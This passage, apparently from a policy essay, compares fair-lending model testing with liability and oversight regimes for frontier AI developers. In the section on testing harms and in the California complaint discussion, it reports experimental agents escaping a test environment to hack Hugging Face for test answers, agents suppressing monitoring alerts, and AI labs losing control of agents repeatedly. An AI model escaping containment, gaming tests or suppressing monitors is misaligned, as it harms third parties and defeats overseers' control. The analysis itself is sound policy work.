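The best evidence would be lenders' own model files. A state regulator could ask each lender for the files on every credit model it approved from 2024 to 2026, then count how many the lender tested for disparities, how many led to a search for alternatives, and how often a fairer model replaced the original. Staffing and vendors' sales would help as a check. Annual reports probably would not help, because most banks' fair lending teams are too small to mention.

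A small survey could detect a fall in testing. If 90 percent of lenders searched for alternatives in 2024 and 75 percent did in 2026, a regulator that surveyed about 100 lenders for each year would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. The survey should include lenders that examiners seldom visited, because on the inspection view their testing should have changed little. The CFPB estimates that Regulation B covers about 12,000 banks and other depository institutions and 482,000 other creditors, and most of those other creditors probably never had a routine fair lending examination.

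The regulator should count accuracy tests too. Burlingham reports in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* that in 2026 federal banking agencies also released looser guidance on managing model risk. If banks cut back on every kind of model testing, the new guidance might explain the fall better than the retreat from disparate impact.

A fall in the number of recorded tests could also mean that lawyers had taken over the testing to keep it privileged, as Workday's lawyers did. The regulator could resolve this ambiguity by measuring the models' disparities itself. If lenders have really stopped searching for fairer models, it should be easier to find a fairer and equally predictive alternative to a model approved in 2026 than to one approved in 2024.

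## What the record implies for frontier AI developers

No US regulator examines developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, the way bank examiners examine lenders. But people can sue these developers, and some legal scholars want to rely mainly on the threat of lawsuits to make them careful. The record in lending, hiring, housing and insurance gives some reason to doubt that this would work. However, lawsuits are better suited to some harms from frontier AI than to discrimination, and much less suited to others.

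### Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the most developed case for liability. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from a weakness in tort law, the law that lets people recover damages from whoever wrongfully injured them. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. A developer that can't be made to pay for a disaster has too little financial reason to prevent it.

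Part of Weil's remedy is strict liability, under which the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. In most accident cases, the injured person has to prove that the defendant was careless. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that frontier AI development belongs in the same category.

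Strict liability would reduce two problems that discrimination lawsuits cause. A firm couldn't escape liability by documenting impressive procedures, so it would have less reason to pay for testing that only looks good. A bad test result would also do less damage in court, because the plaintiff wouldn't need to show that the firm knew about the danger. Knowledge would still matter for punitive damages.

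Weil would use punitive damages for another purpose, which is to charge developers in advance for disasters they could never pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and its developer has $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only

0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million

because it would be bankrupt after the first $100 billion. That leaves $90 million of expected harm that no lawsuit would ever charge to the developer. Now suppose the same model also has a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller, related accident that costs its victims $50 million. To make up the difference, a court would add punitive damages of

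$90 million ÷ 0.01 = $9 billion

whenever the small accident happened. The developer can pay that, so it now has a reason to take the larger risk seriously.

The award would be hard to uphold because it is 180 times the victims' loss, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. It would also be hard to calculate, because the court would need to know the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If that chance were 1 in 20,000, the award should be $4.5 billion, but a jury would have no data to show whether that probability was right.

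In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of the proposal, Weil also agreed that developers might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. In the example, a cheap filter that stopped only the small accident would save the developer an expected $90 million, but it would leave the disaster as likely as before and remove the warning that the small accident would have given. Weil answers that punitive damages should depend heavily on how much reducing the risk of small accidents also reduces the risk of catastrophe. This is the right principle, but it requires the court to estimate one more quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

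His current framework also includes compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). An insurer that might have to pay out billions would want to see a developer's tests before setting a premium. So the proposal depends partly on inspection, though by insurers rather than public examiners.

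### Critics and rival designs

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mainly fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the core problem, that developers impose risks on other people. The history of Title VII somewhat supports the gap-filling view. Although employers have faced lawsuits under it for sixty years, auditors in New York City still found clients who were surprised by their own selection rates.

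*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, most of which insurers could feasibly cover. Anthropic probably could. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's October filing ahead of selling shares to the public. But it has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, and its suppliers would compete with any victims for the money. Smaller developers would go bankrupt much sooner.

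The nuclear industry offers a different model. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that developers be strictly liable for the most serious AI accidents, that nobody else be liable for them, and that the law cap the amount. The paper defends the cap by arguing that insolvency already limits what any company pays, but this defence holds only if the cap is near the company's assets. In the trillion-dollar example, a cap of $20 billion would cut the developer's expected payment from $10 million to $2 million. In return, the public would get a claim that an insurer will honour.

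*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would instead protect developers from tort suits over what their users do, if the developers submit to oversight by private bodies. The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. That exception looked minor in 2025 but has become important because the best-known AI accident of 2026 happened inside a developer's own testing programme.

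### Bills before Congress

Several proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by the agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction. The senators made the lawsuit theory's simplest argument, that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

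A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters because the people an AI system harms are often not the ones who bought it, as with the shoppers whom Rite Aid's software misidentified.

Other senators were negotiating something closer to supervision. Their draft would create a duty of care and might let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. An official who can ask for proof before anything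 goes wrong does much the same job as a bank examiner. How well this would work depends on how often the official would ask and what would happen to developers whose proof was inadequate.

### Where the conditions for lending hold

Lenders became routine testers under unusually favourable conditions. Frontier AI meets some of them, depending on the kind of harm.

| Condition | Lending | Chatbot harm to users | Cyberattacks | Catastrophe |
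|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable harm | Yes | Yes, but its cause is often disputed | Mostly | Not in advance |
| Agreed metric | Largely, without an agreed threshold | Each developer writes its own tests | For a model's skill, not for the chance of an attack | No |
| Many repeated decisions | Yes | Yes | Many uses, few serious attacks | No |
| Identifiable victims | Yes, but they seldom know why they were refused | Yes, often with a transcript | Yes, but the model is hard to trace | Possibly everyone |
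| Defendant able to pay | Usually | Large developers can | Usually | No |

Before a lender uses a model, it can count how many applicants the model would reject in each group. Deaths and hospital admissions are just as easy to count, but a court has to decide whether the chatbot caused them. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old blame ChatGPT for his suicide, while OpenAI says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times. Discrimination plaintiffs partly avoid this problem because a statistical comparison doesn't require them to explain any one rejection.

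Metrics are less settled. Lenders mostly agree on how to calculate a disparity, though they disagree about how large a disparity is acceptable. Chatbot developers each write their own test conversations and their own definition of a good answer, so a score of 91 percent at one company can't be compared with 95 percent at another. There are respectable tests of whether a model can break into a computer system, but they don't measure how likely it is that someone will use the model to do so, or that it will do so unprompted.

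Repetition matters because it lets a firm learn its own risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that explicitly suggested suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week, more than enough to show whether a new model handles such conversations better than the old one. A firm can learn almost nothing from experience about its risk of causing a catastrophe. If ten developers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one each year, there would be a 99 percent chance that none of them did so in a decade, and their records would then look the same as if their risk were zero.

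Victims of chatbots are in a better position to sue than rejected borrowers, because a bereaved family may find thousands of messages on a phone. Those messages provide much of the kind of evidence that a plaintiff in a discrimination case needs discovery to get. A company usually knows when it has suffered a cyberattack, but if criminals carried it out, the company may never find out which model they used. The criminals are also more obviously to blame than the developer.

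Finally, large developers can pay damages for individual deaths and most cyberattacks, but nobody can cover the losses from a catastrophe. Anthropic told investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement was not fully insured.

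The threat of lawsuits will probably be stronger for chatbot harm than it was for hiring algorithms, because the victims know what happened and juries understand it. It will probably be moderately strong when a developer's own agents attack somebody, and weaker when criminals use its model to do so. For a catastrophe, the threat is close to useless unless something like Weil's punitive damages works.

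### Suits over suicide and self-harm

If that reasoning is right, chatbot developers should have changed their testing after families began to sue. The main events of the first 13 months are these:

| Date | Lawsuits and official action | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies over her 14-year-old son's suicide | The company announces new protections for minors the same day |
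| December 2024 | Two families sue Character Technologies in Texas | Three days later it announces a separate model for teenagers |
| April–May 2025 | | OpenAI withdraws a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and says it will test for this before future releases |
| Early August 2025 | | OpenAI announces reminders to take breaks and work on detecting distress; GPT-5's system card reports tests on self-harm |
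| August 26, 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI | OpenAI describes planned safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | FTC orders seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | OpenAI adds two mental health tests to its standard set; Character Technologies says it will end open-ended chats for minors |
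| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | GPT-5.1's system card reports the new tests |

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI (2025) said that its baseline testing for future models would include tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis. This is a real change in pre-deployment testing. It came two months after a lawsuit and is better documented than anything comparable in hiring.

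OpenAI was working on safeguards before the Raine suit, so the timing of its August 26 announcement is less persuasive than it looks. Its system card for GPT-5, published almost three weeks before the suit, reported tests for self-harm content and flattery, and said the company was working on how to measure emotional dependence. The flattery tests followed complaints from users, not a lawsuit. OpenAI also couldn't have designed new safeguards on the day it was sued, so at least some of what it announced that day must already have been under way.

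The suit did draw attention to a specific gap. The day it was filed, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, like those Adam Raine had for months. A test made of single messages would miss this. The Raines also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to release it before a Google product, and discovery could show whether they are right.

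The suit's effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures. Between the filing and the new tests, newspapers covered the death heavily, state attorneys general wrote to the company, parents testified in the Senate, and the FTC issued orders asking companies specifically how they measured and tested for harm before and after deployment. When Character Technologies restricted minors in October, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. It didn't mention its lawsuits, but a defendant's lawyers would probably not have allowed it to.

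An advocate of liability could say that my reading of the dates gives the suit too little credit, because the newspapers and the senators were talking about the suit. This objection has considerable merit. Families who sue can produce publicity and regulatory attention that would not otherwise exist, much as well-publicized discrimination suits brought changes at the headquarters of large employers. The most defensible conclusion is that the suits sped up the changes, mainly by making the deaths public, and that without them the new tests would probably have come later or been weaker.

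Character Technologies responded mostly by restricting its product, much like the employers who dropped their exams after *Griggs*. Its ban on open-ended chats for minors may have protected more teenagers than any test would have, but it provides no evidence about how safe the chatbot is for the adults who still use it. The company and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

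In December 2025 Anthropic, which was not a defendant in these cases, published *Protecting the well-being of our users*, which reported how its models did in test conversations about suicide and self-harm. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Opus 4.1. Families had sued Anthropic's rivals over this kind of harm, so such testing is what we would expect if the lawsuits deterred developers. But Anthropic may already have been running these tests for other reasons and only later decided to publish the results. It may also have been responding to California's chatbot law, which was about to take effect.

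Suits have become much more common since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, and an advocacy group that had already brought a dozen cases filed four more. The states allege, among other things, that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next without enough safety testing. Private suits now also involve harms other than suicide. One family blames ChatGPT for a schedule it drew up for reducing their daughter's epilepsy medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). It is too early to know whether these suits will lead to new tests. But a developer that releases a chatbot now can't assume, as an employer with a hiring algorithm can, that nobody will sue.

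### When the test itself does the harm

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's November 16 complaint against OpenAI (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

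A lender can test a scoring model on old applications without hurting anybody. Testing whether a frontier model can hack is more dangerous, because the model might hack something during the test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, used a flawed test environment and missed signs that agents were getting out. A developer can have good reasons to remove safeguards in a test, since it needs to know what a model could do if somebody else removed them.

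Liability for accidents during testing could lead developers to build better containment, which is what California wants, or to run fewer dangerous tests and learn less about their models. Discrimination law has no real equivalent of this problem. A law that made developers pay for accidents during testing, but seldom for harm after release, would wrongly encourage them to test less.

The timing suggests that the lawsuit did little to prompt OpenAI's repairs. By August 26 the company had reported that it was isolating its tests more thoroughly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The attorney general announced an investigation in September and sued in November. OpenAI may have expected a suit from the start, but it also had to explain an embarrassing accident and protect its own systems, parts of which the agents had also compromised.

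California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each incident once for each defendant, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger figure, and the state also wants the profits from the alleged practices and an order to change them. As with the largest employers, the order and the publicity would probably matter more than the penalty.

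OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If so, the other labs have an obvious reason to check their own test environments. Only their internal records would show whether they did so because of the suit or had already done so because of the attack.

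### Warnings as evidence

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits invoked the state's unfair competition law to ask a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits say the companies endanger public health, interfere with property such as computer systems, and have forced the nonprofits to divert resources to respond (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

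The fair housing group that sued CoreLogic made a similar claim that it had diverted resources, and a federal appeals court rejected it. But California's Supreme Court accepted such a claim under this state law in 2023, so the nonprofits may get further. They would still have to persuade a judge to halt an industry, which may be harder.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world." It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and a passage on uninsurable harm from an amended share filing that Anthropic made two days before the complaint.

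This is the record-keeping problem again, except that these plaintiffs didn't need discovery. A cautious lawyer would now tell an AI executive to stop giving probabilities of disaster in public. That would be a loss, because investors, legislators and employees use such statements to judge how seriously the developer takes the danger.

Still, losing a chief executive's guess about the future would be much less serious than losing test results. California's complaint is more worrying because it uses findings one would want every developer to look for and publish. It draws on OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and on a later research paper that found more capable models are harder to supervise. The state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents. Fear of lawsuits could explain the gap, but so could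 the incidents being minor or involving other companies' confidential information.

Securities law works in the opposite direction, because investors can sue a company that sells shares to the public if it hides a serious risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic accordingly warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Plaintiffs in another kind of lawsuit used the same filing against the company. The threat of investor suits may lead companies to disclose risks, though only in broad terms. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down quite a lot, and a general warning can satisfy a securities lawyer without disclosing any tests.

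Developers can also be sued for acting together on their warnings. Customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in September 2026, alleging that an agreement to coordinate a slowdown broke antitrust law (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). A developer that warns of danger may face a suit from the nonprofits if it carries on, or from customers if it slows down with its rivals. Slowing down alone is legally safer but loses the most business.

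### Evaluators inside the companies

The nearest thing to bank examination at a frontier developer began in October 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of employees. The company compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

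These arrangements share some of the features that made bank examinations effective. The evaluators are there before anything goes wrong, they can ask to see tests, and staff know the evaluators will still be there next month. Unlike bank examiners, they also publish their results, so customers and legislators can learn from them.

However, a developer's evaluator who finds a serious problem can only write about it, whereas a bank examiner can order the bank to correct it. A bank also can't choose its examiner, limit what the examiner looks at, or end the relationship if it dislikes the findings.

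METR's first results under this kind of access show both its value and its limits. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, a criticism that shows the evaluation was more than decorative. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. That may be a good reason. A public examiner would also have kept the evidence confidential, but could have acted on it.

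California's experience shows why compulsion matters. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Whoever is right, the attorney general had to start from outside the company, two months after the attack, with lawyers on both sides. An on-site examiner with a legal right to the incident log would have had the full list within hours.

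### What the frontier safety laws require

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models. All three deal with testing, but they ask for different things.

| Law | What it requires on testing | Who can enforce it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and follow it; report a summary of the assessments when releasing a model | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
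| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reporting of incidents | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document it | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

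SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like Colorado's rule for insurers, it doesn't specify a test or a result that would stop a release. A developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so a cautious lawyer might prefer a vague one. Developers must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. This requirement is important after the Hugging Face attack, which involved unreleased models.

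New York's version puts its office in the Department of Financial Services, which already examines insurers and many lenders. The department probably knows as well as any US agency how to ask a firm for a model's documentation. But the governor's amendments removed the original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the office will mostly check disclosures.

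The European law comes closest to supervision. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A fine of 3 percent of revenue would cost a developer far more than California's $1 million. These powers are four months old, so there is no record yet of whether the Commission uses them regularly. The federal contractor reviews of the 1980s suggest that even frequent visits may do little if penalties are rare.

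Neither American law lets victims sue for a violation, but they can still bring ordinary tort claims. A developer that had not followed its own published framework would have trouble explaining why in such a case.

### What each view would recommend

Someone who believes lawsuits drive testing would support the CLAIM Act or something stronger, strict liability for harm by a developer's own agents, and mandatory insurance. On the evidence so far, these measures would help most with chatbot harm and accidents like the Hugging Face attack, where victims exist, know who harmed them and can be compensated. It would also make sense to require small developers to have insurance early on.

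The inspection view implies making evaluators' voluntary access a legal right. A regulator would visit on a schedule, ask for the tests of every model, including those used only internally, and be able to delay a release. Experience in lending suggests that this would get the tests done and documented, but it gives less reason to expect that developers would make large sacrifices in response to the results. Upstart refused its monitor's standard for how much accuracy to give up, and a frontier developer would be giving up far more. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An inspector would therefore need an agreed standard for what counts as a dangerous result, and lending regulators never supplied an equivalent.

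Those who think lawsuits discourage testing would protect test results from being used in court. Congress could make safety evaluations and incident reports inadmissible against the developer that produced them, provided the developer fixed the problems it found. The law would have to cover model evaluations expressly, which the 1996 privilege for lenders does not. It should also let developers give results to a regulator without losing the protection, as banks can. Victims would lose some of their best evidence, but they could still prove the harm in other ways. That seems a reasonable compromise for chatbots, where the victim's family has the transcript. Strict liability would make the lost evidence matter even less, because victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness.

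A legislature could adopt strict liability, inspection and protected test results together. They compete mainly for political effort. In the Senate draft they also conflict legally, because a federal law that overrode the states might remove SB 53 before anything replaced it.

### Whether discrimination law is the right comparison

The most serious objection is that discrimination is a poor guide to how AI developers would respond to the threat of lawsuits. A disparity is a pattern across many decisions, which are often profitable and may each look reasonable. Firms have little commercial reason to look for one, and few victims notice. But an AI system that kills a customer or hacks a business partner has failed by the developer's own standards. On this view, it is unsurprising that the threat of lawsuits did little to make employers calculate impact ratios, and this tells us very little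 about whether the same threat would make an AI company test for dangerous behaviour. Drugs, aircraft and cars would be better comparisons, because they can also cause physical harm and are also supposed to be safe.

Frontier developers' history supports the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks by 2023, before any statute required it or anyone had sued over such a harm. None of the three answers explains this testing, which probably came from the founders' fears, the staff's convictions and the wish to avoid a scandal.

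I think a defender of the comparison might answer that the objection proves less than it seems to, because it concerns why firms begin to test, not what happens when a test becomes expensive.

A developer may sincerely want to know whether its model is dangerous and still cut a month of testing to a week when a rival is about to release something. Similarly, some lenders test their models but refuse to give up any accuracy for a fairer one. The comparison with lenders is most useful for understanding how much firms will give up for safety or fairness, and for practical matters such as who sees the test results, who can demand them and whether the firm could pay for harm the tests missed. It is least useful for predicting how much developers would test if nobody made them. Product safety law would be a better guide to that for chatbots, and there may be no good precedent for a catastrophe.
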